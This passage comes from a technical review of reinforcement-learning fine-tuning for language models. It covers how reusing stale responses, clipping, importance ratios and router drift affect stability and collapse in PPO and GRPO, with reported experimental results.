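$$\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

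Here μ_old is the probability that the generating software computed, and π_old is the probability that the training software computes from the same weights. The first factor is the software mismatch and the second is the drift caused by updates. The mismatch comes from differences in numerical precision and low-level arithmetic routines. The generating software can even give slightly different results for the same text, depending on what else is in the batch. Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of software on a 30-billion-parameter model with identical weights and found that the ratios of low-probability tokens varied widely.

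The mismatch can cause collapse even without reuse. Zheng and colleagues made one update per batch of 1,024 responses and, as a stress test, generated the responses at lower numerical precision than they used for training. Training stayed stable when they weighted each token by the first factor, but performance soon collapsed when they left the weight out.

Some programs instead run the finished responses through the training software before the first update and use those log-probabilities in the ratio. The ratio is then 1 at the first update, but the mismatch remains and the ratio no longer measures it. Qi and colleagues started with a stable method that limited how far the policy could move from the probabilities recorded during generation. When they measured that distance from the recomputed probabilities instead, the mismatch grew and performance collapsed.

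*Mixture-of-experts* models add another kind of change, because a router picks a few subnetworks, called experts, to process each token. A small numerical difference can change the router's choice, so a token may pass through different experts during generation and training. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this router drift in *Router Drift Control*. The router's choices also change as the weights change during reuse.

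Their experiments suggest that routing matters more when there are more updates per batch. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with GRPO on batches of 2,048 responses. The model scored 61.2% on a set of logic puzzles with one update per batch, and 46.3% with four updates of 512 responses each. When they made the training software use the same experts that the generating software had used, the scores were 63.0% and 55.2%, so the fall was about half as large. Each gradient was also computed from fewer responses in the four-update runs, so router drift and the age of the responses may not explain the whole fall.

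### Gauges of drift

Developers usually track drift with two numbers. The first is an estimate of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\widehat{\text{KL}} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The average runs over the tokens in the batch, so the program can compute it from log-probabilities it already has. The other measure is the *share of clipped tokens*. Some programs count every token whose ratio is outside the clipping bounds, and others count only those whose gradient the clip removes. Both numbers are zero when the two policies are identical and usually grow as the program makes more updates on a batch.

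The share of clipped tokens and the KL estimate are both averages, so they can miss a small number of harmful tokens. If 200 rare tokens in a batch of two million each have a ratio of 10, they raise the share of clipped tokens by at most 0.01 percentage points. They also lower the KL estimate slightly, because it averages the old log-probability minus the new one, which is negative for a token that has become more probable. But if advantages are equal and the clip doesn't remove these tokens' gradients, their total gradient on their own scores is as large as that of about 200,000 tokens with probability 0.99.

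In a test with a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics, Miao and colleagues found a clear spike in the size of the output layer's gradient when performance began to collapse, but not in the KL divergence, the share of clipped tokens or the size of the whole gradient.

The gauges also use only the tokens that the model chose. At each position, the model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, and one ratio is a noisy sample of how much that whole distribution has changed. Neither gauge detects router drift reliably. Jin and colleagues show that two experts can give the same output for a token, so all the probabilities are the same whichever expert the router picks, but its choice determines which expert's weights change in training.

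Another sign is falling entropy, which means the model's choice of the next token becomes less random. Xi and colleagues found that entropy fell faster when they trained on older responses. Entropy also falls when a model becomes more confident for good reason, so a decline alone doesn't show that something is wrong.

### When collapse comes

Song and colleagues measured how response age and learning rate together determine whether training collapses. They trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters on mathematics problems, using asynchronous GRPO with no extra correction for old responses. The policy that generated the responses received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates. They counted an abrupt, severe fall in reward as collapse. The table shows the update at which collapse occurred, which was the same for both models.

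| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | none | none |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | none |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes. Every run stayed stable when this product was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. The time of collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the learning rate doubled the number of updates before collapse. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested with 16 updates between refreshes, showed the same inverse relationship but lasted twice as long at each learning rate.

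Some of these runs improved for a while before they collapsed, so good early results don't show that a setting is safe. A lower learning rate may only postpone the collapse. With 32 updates between refreshes, training collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ but was still stable after about 1,400 at 8 × 10⁻⁸.

The results in the table are less precise than they look. Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when they refreshed the generating policy, so with 32 updates between refreshes, they couldn't have recorded one before update 32. They ran most settings with one random seed, although three seeds gave the same collapse times for the three-billion-parameter model with 32 updates between refreshes. The models were small, and the limits will probably differ for other models and tasks.

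If the generating policy stays fixed for 16 updates, its responses are as old at each update as they would be in one pass over a batch split into 16 minibatches. In one pass, as in these experiments, each update uses different responses. Several passes repeat the responses and fit the same noise again, so the safe limit is probably lower for 16 updates made in four passes than for 16 made in one.

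If the rule carries over, it also limits how much reuse can help. The optimizer in these experiments, AdamW, keeps its steps at roughly the same size regardless of the gradient's size, so the number of updates times the learning rate roughly caps how far the weights can move on one batch. A developer already near the limit who doubled the number of passes would have to halve the learning rate, and the model would move no further per batch than before. Reuse would then help only when a developer's current settings leave the model well short of the limit.

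## What does clipping do when responses are used again?

PPO's protection against drift is the clip, which at each update either keeps a token's gradient or sets it to zero. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, write the gradient of one token as

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = \mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}} \cdot \hat A_t \cdot r_t(\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

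The last factor is the change in the weights that makes the token more probable. The advantage Â_t and the ratio r_t scale that change, and the advantage's sign determines whether the token's probability goes up or down. The factor 1_clip is 0 when the clip removes the token's gradient and 1 otherwise.

### The four cases

With the usual bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, a token whose ratio is outside this range falls into one of four cases. The table shows them for advantages of +2 and −2 and ratios of 1.5 and 0.5.

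| Advantage | Ratio | Ratio × advantage | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Weight on the gradient | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | none |
| +2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | +1.0 | raises it |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 | lowers it |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 | none |

The clip removes a token's gradient when earlier updates have already moved its probability a long way in the direction its advantage favours. If the probability has moved the other way, the gradient remains and pushes the probability back towards its old value.

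The ratio multiplies these remaining gradients, so they can be very large or very small. A token with an advantage of −2 and a ratio of 10 has a weight of −20, whereas a token with an advantage of +2 never has a weight above 2.4. The formula therefore does not limit how strongly one update can push down a bad token that has become much more probable. A token with an advantage of +2 and a ratio of 0.01 has a weight of only 0.02, so when updates on other responses have made a good token much less probable, its own gradient does little to restore it.

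Once clipping has removed a token's gradient, the objective doesn't push the token's probability back toward its original value. Suppose the generating policy gave a token with a positive advantage a probability of 0.40 and the current policy gives it 0.60, so the ratio is 1.5 and the gradient is zero. If updates on other tokens then raise the probability to 0.80, the ratio is 2 and the gradient is still zero. A penalty on the distance between the two policies would have grown and pushed the probability back down.

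The clip doesn't limit the size of a step. The program checks the ratio before the step, so a token at 1.19 still contributes its full gradient, and one large step can take its ratio well past 1.2. AdamW also steps along a running average of past gradients. At the common setting of 0.9, a gradient still has about 35% of its initial weight in that average ten updates later, so the model keeps moving in a direction for some time after the clip has removed the gradient that started the movement.

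### How often the clip acts

With one update per batch, clipping has no effect. Li and colleagues found that no tokens were clipped in any of their runs of this kind. Solway (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning*, trained a summarization model with one update per batch and kept the clipped formula, while noting that the clipping was redundant. Lambert points out that a program that takes one gradient step per sample can leave out the clipping code.

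Clipping can remove gradients because of rounding differences between the generating and training software, rather than because the policy has drifted. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by computing two ratios. They weight each token by the ratio of its current probability to the generating software's probability, but decide whether to clip it using the ratio of two probabilities from the training software.

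When each batch is used for several updates, the clip is active, but rarely. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, used PPO for RLHF to train models with about seven billion parameters to summarize posts and give helpful and harmless replies. On average, the clip was active less than 5% of the time in each batch. When they switched clipping off for both the policy and the value model, the reward curves hardly changed. When they also removed the ratio and set λ to 1, which leaves a plain policy gradient, performance stayed the same or rose slightly. They argue that a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens before reinforcement learning starts, so very large policy changes are rare. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reported that different clip values made little difference and that the clip stabilized training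 less well than a constraint on the KL divergence.

These RLHF results come from training on short responses with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the dialogue experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues, replies averaged 16.5 tokens after PPO and 39 after the plain policy gradient. A model that reasons about mathematics often writes thousands of tokens, and developers who train on verifiable rewards often leave out the penalty, so the policy can move further from the reference model.

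The clip can act less often in mathematics training than in RLHF. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with four updates per batch, and the clip affected only about 0.04% of tokens. It may still matter, because a few tokens can supply much of the gradient.

### Removing the correction or the clip

In PPO's gradient, the ratio multiplies each term to correct for the older policy, and it also triggers the clip. Zhang and colleagues removed these functions one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight responses each, and they made two updates per batch, each on half of the prompts.

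Setting the multiplier to 1 while keeping the clip had almost no effect on stability over 300 steps, and the model learned only slightly less well. Keeping the multiplier and removing the clip made training unstable. Zhang and colleagues also removed the correction from three variants of GRPO, and training remained stable.

Without the correction, the gradient is biased, but after one or two updates most ratios are still close to 1 and the bias is small. The correction can also increase the variance of the gradient, which depends on the square of the ratio. A token with a ratio of 10 contributes 100 times as much to the average squared gradient as it would with a weight of 1. Zhang and colleagues expect the correction to matter more as the number of updates per batch grows.

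Large weights can't be the only reason training needs the clip. Zhang and colleagues also removed both the correction and the clip, so that no token had a large weight, and training was still unstable. In a similar test, modelled on a published method that uses neither, both runs collapsed after about 120 to 180 steps. A strong enough penalty on the KL divergence stabilized that method. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the clip helps mainly by limiting how far the policy moves. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that clipping became essential once they made several updates per batch.

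Not all three variants need the clip. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by its standard deviation, reached a final reward after 300 steps of 0.74 with the full ratio, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates per response. If one of eight responses is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of about 2.6, and Dr. GRPO gives it about 0.9. If four are right, the advantages are 1 and 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to prompts with very few right or wrong answers. I think this uneven scaling matters more than the overall size of the updates, because AdamW largely cancels a factor that is the same for every token.

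Tian, Xie and Wei also found that training with four updates per batch worked without a tight clip. They widened the range from 0.8–1.2 to 0–5, so that fewer than one in a million tokens were clipped. After 4,096 updates, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 47.7%, compared with 47.3% for the usual range. The run also included a rule for dropping harmful responses, explained later in this section, but that rule never took effect. The 0.4-point difference is too small to show that the wider range is better, but the result shows that the usual range wasn't needed in this case.

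### Collapse with a single update

If clipping keeps GRPO stable, training with one update per batch should be risky even though every response is fresh. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Countdown by using all 1,024 responses in one update. The reward rose at first and then collapsed within 800 steps, while the policy moved far from its starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, trained on mathematics with one update per batch, also got much worse late in training.

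They then added a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.001, but the reward still fell to zero around step 900. They tried only this coefficient and say that a stronger penalty might delay or prevent the collapse.

By contrast, all 25 of Li and colleagues' runs with one update per batch of 1,024 responses stayed stable. Zheng and colleagues also found that the plain policy gradient, with a correction for the software mismatch, was the most stable method with one update per batch.

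Batch size and learning rate don't explain the difference in any simple way, because Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used 128 prompts with eight responses each, AdamW, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. A learning rate that is too high can make performance rise and then fall. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a one-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on school mathematics peaked at step 30 and then lost 10 points, but its learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁵, thirty times as high.

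But the number of responses that contributed to the gradient may have differed. When all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward, GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. At the start and end of two runs in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, between 112 and 184 of the 256 responses in a batch contributed to the gradient. Li and colleagues used a value model, which usually gives a nonzero advantage even when all eight responses are right or all are wrong. Their only failures with one update per batch came with 256 or 512 responses, so the effective batch size could matter. But those runs also used rewards that Li and colleagues later abandoned.

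Run length alone can't account for the difference, even though Zhang and colleagues say that this kind of collapse comes late. The runs that Li and colleagues list for their main comparison lasted only 300 to 378 steps, but they continued from a policy that had already gone through about 670 updates, also with one update per batch. The supervised PPO run therefore reached a total of about 970 updates without a collapse, compared with 800 steps on Countdown, although the first 470 of those updates used batches of 512 responses.

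The definition of failure also differs. Li and colleagues call a run collapsed if its entropy falls below 0.35 times its starting value, and they count a run as stable even if its accuracy declines. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, entropy fell from 0.72 to about 0.11 while accuracy kept improving, so Li and colleagues' rule would count this healthy run as a collapse. But their supervised PPO run stayed healthy in both entropy and accuracy. It solved 52.2% of its training problems at the start and 55.8% after 300 steps. This slow improvement suggests that the policy wasn't moving much, which would have made it easier to keep stable.

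The most plausible remaining difference is how the two methods penalize the tokens of a failed response. Suppose a model solves a problem in seven out of eight attempts. GRPO gives every token of the failed response an advantage of about −2.6, including the many tokens that were correct. A well-trained value model predicts a reward of about 0.875 at the start of the response, so the first tokens get an advantage of about −0.875 before normalization. As the mistake becomes visible, the prediction falls towards 0 and the advantage shrinks with it, so the later tokens, which only follow from the mistake, get almost no penalty. Zhang and colleagues suspect that GRPO's uniform penalty gradually weakens skills the model already has. Training the same model for 1,000 updates with each kind of advantage would test this directly.

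### Skipping responses the model is already sure of

Zhang and colleagues looked for a safeguard that would still work when every ratio is 1. They started from how much a policy changes, in KL divergence, when the probability p of one token changes by a small amount δ. The smallest possible change is approximately

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2\,p\,(1-p)}$$

When a token's probability p changes by δ = 0.001, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is 0.000002 at p = 0.5 and about 0.00005 at p = 0.99, which is 25 times as much. The same change in probability therefore changes the policy much more when the model is nearly certain of the token than when it is uncertain.

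*Likelihood-gated policy optimization* (LGPO) uses no probability ratio and no clipping. It averages the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to a response's tokens, and skips the whole response if the average is above −0.15, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.86. It applies a plain policy gradient to the remaining responses.

With one update per batch, LGPO stayed stable on Countdown for the full 800 steps. With four updates per batch on mathematics, LGPO averaged 26.0% on four benchmarks with the three-billion-parameter model, compared with 25.5% for GRPO. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, LGPO scored 34.0% and GRPO scored 33.0%. One pass through about 7,500 training problems took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 hours with GRPO, because LGPO didn't have to run the finished responses through the model an extra time to get the old probabilities. The time difference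 would be smaller for a program that reuses the probabilities recorded during generation.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the rule to find out which part of it mattered:

- Skipping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so having fewer responses doesn't explain the stability.
- Skipping confident responses only some of the time also led to collapse, and it came earlier when the program skipped fewer of them.
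- Skipping confident responses only when their advantage was positive still led to collapse.
- Also skipping responses with a typical token probability below 0.6 made no useful difference. The reward after 500 steps was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary rule.

The third result suggests that confident responses with negative advantages are a source of collapse. On Countdown, LGPO skipped 24.7% of all training tokens. Nearly half of the skipped tokens had an advantage of zero and would have contributed nothing, 45.1% had negative advantages, and 6.1% had positive ones. So skipped tokens with negative advantages made up about 11% of all training tokens, and those with positive advantages only about 1.5%.

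*GRPODropout* (2026) reports that removing some high-probability responses with positive advantages improves GRPO and slows the fall in entropy, on three sizes of model and ten benchmarks. This result is compatible with LGPO's, although the two seem to conflict. GRPODropout leaves GRPO's loss unchanged, including the clip, whereas LGPO has no clip. GRPODropout also recentres the advantages of the responses it keeps. Removing positive responses may help a run that the clip already protects without being enough to replace the clip.

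The formula for the KL divergence doesn't fully explain why LGPO works. It gives the divergence that results from a fixed change in probability, but a plain gradient step changes confident tokens the least, because their gradients are tiny. Zhang and colleagues answer that AdamW makes the size of a step largely independent of the size of the gradient. But AdamW rescales the whole batch's gradient, so it doesn't enlarge one token's share relative to the others. Their argument therefore works best when the model has become confident about nearly everything and the whole gradient is small. This would fit a collapse late in training, but it's a conjecture. Looser LGPO thresholds led to early collapse, while stricter ones held the reward down and eventually destabilized training too.

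Zhang and colleagues also made more updates per batch on Countdown, up to 16. Runs with eight updates lasted 400 steps and runs with 16 lasted 800, so the table is more useful for comparing methods than for judging the effect of the number of updates.

| Method | Updates per batch | Highest reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the usual clip | 8 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| LGPO | 8 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
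| GRPO with the usual clip | 16 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| LGPO | 16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| LGPO's gate and the usual clip together | 16 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

None of these runs collapsed, even though the learning rate of 10⁻⁶ multiplied by 16 updates is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, five times the level at which every run by Song and colleagues collapsed. Their limit therefore doesn't apply to this setup. At 16 updates, GRPO with the clip reached a lower reward than LGPO without it, and adding the clip to LGPO reduced the reward. This suggests that the clip was removing useful gradients as well as harmful ones.

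### A thousand updates on one batch

Tian, Xie and Wei tested a much more extreme case of this problem. They generated enough responses for 1,024 updates at once, with 32 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt, or about 262,000 responses per batch. They used each response only once, but the last updates still trained on text from a policy more than 1,000 updates old.

With the probability ratio clipped to the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned for a while and then levelled off. The share of clipped tokens kept growing, and these tokens contributed no gradient. Updates on early minibatches also change the probabilities of tokens in later ones, so many of those tokens are already past the bound before the model first trains on them, and clipping removes their gradients. On five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy was 4 to 9 points lower than with four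 updates per batch, for the same total number of updates.

They then widened the range to 0–5. A ratio is always positive, so the lower bound of 0 never takes effect, and tokens with negative advantages always keep their gradients. Tokens with positive advantages keep theirs until they have become five times as probable. The model learned much faster at the start, which shows that the old responses still contained useful information, but its performance collapsed partway through training.

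Before the collapse, the average ratio for tokens with negative advantages fell sharply, while in stable runs it stayed close to 1. The model was making the text of its worse responses extremely improbable. To find out which updates caused the collapse, Tian, Xie and Wei masked different parts of the responses that contained tokens with a negative advantage and a ratio below 0.0001. Masked tokens contribute no gradient.

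| Masked tokens, in responses with negative advantages | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Collapse |
| Only the tokens with ratios below 0.0001 | Collapse |
| Every token after the first such token, except others with ratios below 0.0001 | Stable |
| Every token after the first such token | Stable |
| The whole response | Stable |

The very unlikely tokens themselves did little harm because their gradients were multiplied by ratios close to zero. The harm came from the ordinary tokens after them. The program kept lowering the probabilities of these tokens at close to full strength, although the current policy would almost never reach them. This error comes from leaving out the product of the earlier tokens' ratios. Clipping doesn't account for it because it depends only on each token's own ratio.

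The masks that worked removed many more tokens than the one that failed. In later runs with the same model, masking the ordinary tokens after the first unlikely one removed 11.7% of tokens while the model trained on the first batch, and also masking the other unlikely tokens raised this only to 13.4%. The experiment had no control mask that removed an equal number of negative-advantage tokens at random, so part of the benefit could come simply from pushing down fewer tokens.

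Both teams traced collapse to responses with negative advantages. Zhang and colleagues found the problem in responses that the model considers very likely, while Tian, Xie and Wei found it in responses with a token that has become almost impossible. A response can be of both kinds, although they seem opposite, because a token that has become 10,000 times less likely lowers the average log-probability of a 3,000-token response by only about 0.003. LGPO could therefore still class such a response as confident.

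The upper bound remained useful after Tian, Xie and Wei had solved the problem with negative advantages. With the mask applied to whole responses, average accuracy was 47.3% with an upper bound of 3, 48.0% with 5 and 47.8% with 10, but only 43.6% with no upper bound. The upper bound affects only tokens with positive advantages, so the drop must have come from raising the probabilities of those tokens too far. All three bounds prevented this, so the bound could be much looser than PPO's usual 1.2.

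## What happens when one batch is split into many minibatches?

A single pass over a split batch uses each response once, but the later minibatches train a policy that the earlier ones have already changed. With N minibatches, the average response is (N − 1)/2 updates old when the policy trains on it. That is 0.5 updates for two minibatches and 511.5 for 1,024.

Results differ on how much splitting a batch into many minibatches matters. In one experiment, performance fell with more than two minibatches per batch. In another, about a thousand minibatches per batch worked as well as ordinary training on most of the models. The results differ partly because the researchers held different things fixed.

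### Two ways to make more updates per batch

A developer who wants eight updates per batch instead of one can either split the batch into eight smaller minibatches or keep the minibatch size and generate eight times as many responses before training. The table compares the two methods, starting from one update on 1,024 responses.

| | One update | Smaller minibatches | Larger batch |
|---|---|---|---|
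| Responses per batch | 1,024 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| Responses per update | 1,024 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Updates from 8,192 responses | 8 | 64 | 8 |
| Generation phases for 8,192 responses | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Average age of a response, in updates | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Splitting a batch into eight minibatches changes three things. More updates happen between generating a response and training on it. Each gradient averages an eighth as many responses, so its random error is about 2.8 times as large. And with eight times as many AdamW steps, the weights can move up to eight times as far for the same number of responses. Any of these changes could explain a loss of performance, and the extra movement alone could explain a gain.

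A larger batch changes only how many updates the model has gone through since it generated the responses. The minibatch size and the number of updates that use each response stay the same.

### Cutting a fixed batch into smaller pieces

*Magistral* (2025), a technical report on the first reasoning models from the AI company Mistral, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, using batches and minibatches of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 responses. The learning rate was constant. Training was asynchronous, with 4,096 responses in progress at a time, and the generating GPUs switched to new weights in the middle of a response.

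When each batch was a single minibatch, the batch size made little difference to the training reward after a given number of prompts, although training was less stable with batches of 1,024 responses. With the batch fixed at 8,192 responses, splitting it into more than two minibatches lowered the reward.

The most informative comparison is between runs with the same minibatch size. Splitting a batch of 8,192 responses into minibatches of 1,024 gives one update per 1,024 responses, as does generating separate batches of 1,024. The gradient noise, learning rate and total number of updates are the same, but the generating policy receives new weights less often when the batch is split. The split batch did worse, and noisy gradients and extra policy movement can't explain the difference. The cause was probably that later updates used responses generated with older weights.

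The separate small batches weren't perfectly fresh either. About four successive versions of the policy generated a typical response, because 4,096 responses were in progress at once and the weights changed after every 1,024. But each version was only one update ahead of the previous one, and the newest generated the last tokens.

For this experiment, the researchers report training reward curves for one small model, but no benchmark scores. Based on the result, they made one update per batch in their final training runs. They also limited the number of responses in progress to twice the batch size.

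Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *RLEP*, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with either 16 or eight updates per batch. They started from the settings of DAPO, an open-source GRPO recipe with a higher upper clipping bound. The model learned faster at first with 16 updates, but its accuracy, measured on the best or the most common of several answers, declined late in training. With eight updates, the accuracy curve was smoother and ended higher.

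Zhang, Fu and colleagues describe their batch as "512 samples" in one place and as 512 prompts in another, and they split it into minibatches of 32 or 64. They generated 16 responses per prompt, so if the unit is prompts, as seems likely, the batch had 8,192 responses and each minibatch had 512 or 1,024. In that case, someone who read the unit as responses would use batches and minibatches one-sixteenth the intended size.

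They suggest that minibatch size matters because it affects how many samples the clip acts on. However, a learning rate that is too high can also cause fast early progress followed by a decline. Sixteen updates can move the weights twice as far per batch as eight, and the table of settings lists no change in learning rate to compensate. The experiment therefore supports using eight updates rather than sixteen at those settings, but it doesn't show that old responses caused the decline.

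### Higher training reward, little gain on tests

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared one, two and four updates per batch when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Each batch had 16 responses per prompt and probably 256 prompts, for a total of 4,096 responses. The other settings stayed the same, including a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the minibatches had 4,096, 2,048 and 1,024 responses.

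More updates raised the reward on the training problems. The table shows results on five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 answers per question. The second column is the average accuracy that Jin, Gao and colleagues report, with each benchmark weighted equally. The third is the average recalculated from their scores with each question weighted equally. The fourth is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the 64, averaged over benchmarks as in the second column.

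| Updates per batch | Accuracy, benchmarks weighted equally | Accuracy, questions weighted equally | At least one right answer | Final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.1% | 60.1% | 74.4% | 0.118 |
| 2 | 44.8% | 59.0% | 73.2% | 0.023 |
| 4 | 45.0% | 56.1% | 71.3% | 0.018 |

Four updates per batch scored 0.9 points higher than one on the reported average, but that difference is too small to count as an improvement. Jin, Gao and colleagues trained the model with one update per batch on eight subsets of the data, containing about 1,250 to 10,000 problems. Those eight averages varied by 1.2 points, from 43.1% to 44.3%. They also chose each run's checkpoint by its score on AIME 2025, one of the five benchmarks in the average.

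Weighting questions equally turns the small gain into a loss of four points, because the benchmarks differ greatly in size. Between one update and four, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 72.1% on MATH500 (500 questions) and from 34.6% to 31.1% on Minerva Math (272 questions, inferred from its scores). It rose from 64.4% to 75.4% on AMC 2023 (only 40 questions, also inferred). All three changes lie outside the range of the eight subset runs, so they are probably more than noise, and the extra updates probably made the model better at some kinds of problem and worse at others.

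The drop in the share of questions with at least one right answer is consistent with the falling entropy, because a model that keeps giving similar answers has fewer chances to find a correct one. Jin, Gao and colleagues suggest that too many updates lead to overfitting. If so, the model overfitted to the training problems rather than to particular responses, since each response contributed to only one gradient and the training reward is measured on newly generated answers.

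When Jin, Gao and colleagues raised the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28, entropy rose during training, and it rose faster with more updates. In their experiments, more updates amplified the rise or fall in entropy that the other settings produced.

### Generating a larger batch

Zheng and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, kept the minibatch at 1,024 responses and made the batch larger to speed up training. Extra GPUs can't shorten the wait for a single long response, but they can generate more responses in the same time. A developer with many GPUs can therefore generate 8,192 responses in roughly the time needed for 1,024 and then make eight updates instead of one.

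The experiments trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on 4,096 mathematics problems, using 16 responses per prompt. Batches of 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 responses gave two, four or eight updates per batch, respectively. The model generated responses at low precision, as in the single-update runs.

With two or four updates per batch, training collapsed early if either the clip or *routing replay* was missing. Routing replay makes the model use the same experts during training as it did before the updates. With both protections, the runs reached about the same peak accuracy on three competition benchmarks as the stable runs with one update per batch. A batch eight times as large did not necessarily reduce accuracy.

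Replay can repeat either the experts that the training software picks with the generating policy's weights or the experts that the generating software actually used. The first form worked better with two updates per batch, but with four or eight it scored slightly lower and didn't keep training stable.

Zheng and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because the two forms affect the gradient differently. Fixing the experts changes the policy being trained, because the current weights might have picked different ones. The first form leaves the first minibatch unaffected, since the weights haven't changed yet. The second form affects every minibatch but also removes a source of software mismatch. With two updates, the first form leaves half the minibatches unaffected, but with eight it leaves only one in eight unaffected, so the second form's better protection against mismatch would matter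 more.

These results look better than those of Jin, Wang and colleagues, whose mixture-of-experts model scored almost eight points lower on logic puzzles with four updates than with one, even when they replayed the experts. That group made the extra updates by shrinking the minibatches, while Zheng and colleagues kept 1,024 responses in every gradient and found no comparable gap. The tasks differ, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that smaller minibatches are harmful in themselves.

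### A search agent that collapsed

Training can fail in another way when the model uses tools. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by querying a search engine over several turns. The model improved quickly at first, but around steps 250 to 300, the advantages from the value model began to vary widely and the share of valid search calls dropped sharply. The policy's gradient then became extremely large, and the success rate collapsed. On two sets of questions, averaged over three runs, the final model scored well below its earlier checkpoints.

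Shortly before the collapse, the clip acted mostly on formatting symbols such as angle brackets, which the model uses to mark where a query begins and ends. If the model gets these symbols wrong, the search call fails and it has to continue without the retrieved text. A search agent needs the right format at every turn, whereas a mathematics answer needs it mainly at the end, so small errors in the probabilities of a few common tokens can do more damage in search than in mathematics.

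Li, Elmahdy and colleagues attribute the collapse to updates on old responses, errors in the value model, and a poor match between single tokens and whole turns. They say memory limits force developers to split batches into minibatches and update on each in turn, but gradient accumulation solves the memory problem without extra updates. A run with gradient accumulation would be a good control, since it would show whether the collapse came from the older responses or from the value model.

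The fragile format can't be the only cause, because PPO also got much worse late in the run when training Qwen3-4B on mathematics in an asynchronous system. That result is an average over three random seeds.

### Seventy-four runs of one model

*Unlocking the Critic*, by Li, Li and colleagues, gives broader but less controlled evidence from 74 training runs of a four-billion-parameter model. Of the 29 runs with more than one update per batch, 23 (79%) failed, compared with eight (18%) of the 45 runs with one update.

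The difference is too large to ignore, but the runs were not a controlled experiment on the number of updates. The update count combines minibatches and passes, so grouping runs by it mixes those that used each response once with those that reused responses.

All eight failures with one update came from the 20 runs with fewer than 1,024 responses per batch, a 40% failure rate. If the runs with several updates used small batches more often, that alone would raise their failure rate. The rewards that Li, Li and colleagues later abandoned may also have caused some failures.

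Defining failure by entropy can also make extra updates look worse than they are. Li, Li and colleagues set the limit at 0.35 times the starting entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues measured an entropy of 0.366 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, so the limit for that model would be about 0.128. All three of their runs ended below it, including the one with a single update, yet their average accuracy had more than doubled from the original 20.4%. Under the usual clipping bounds, more updates made entropy fall faster, so more of those runs will count as failures whether or not the model has become worse.

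The record is still a useful warning to anyone who trains this model with similar settings. But it gives a poor estimate of how much risk a second minibatch adds, because it includes no comparison of runs that differ only in the number of minibatches.

### A thousand updates per batch

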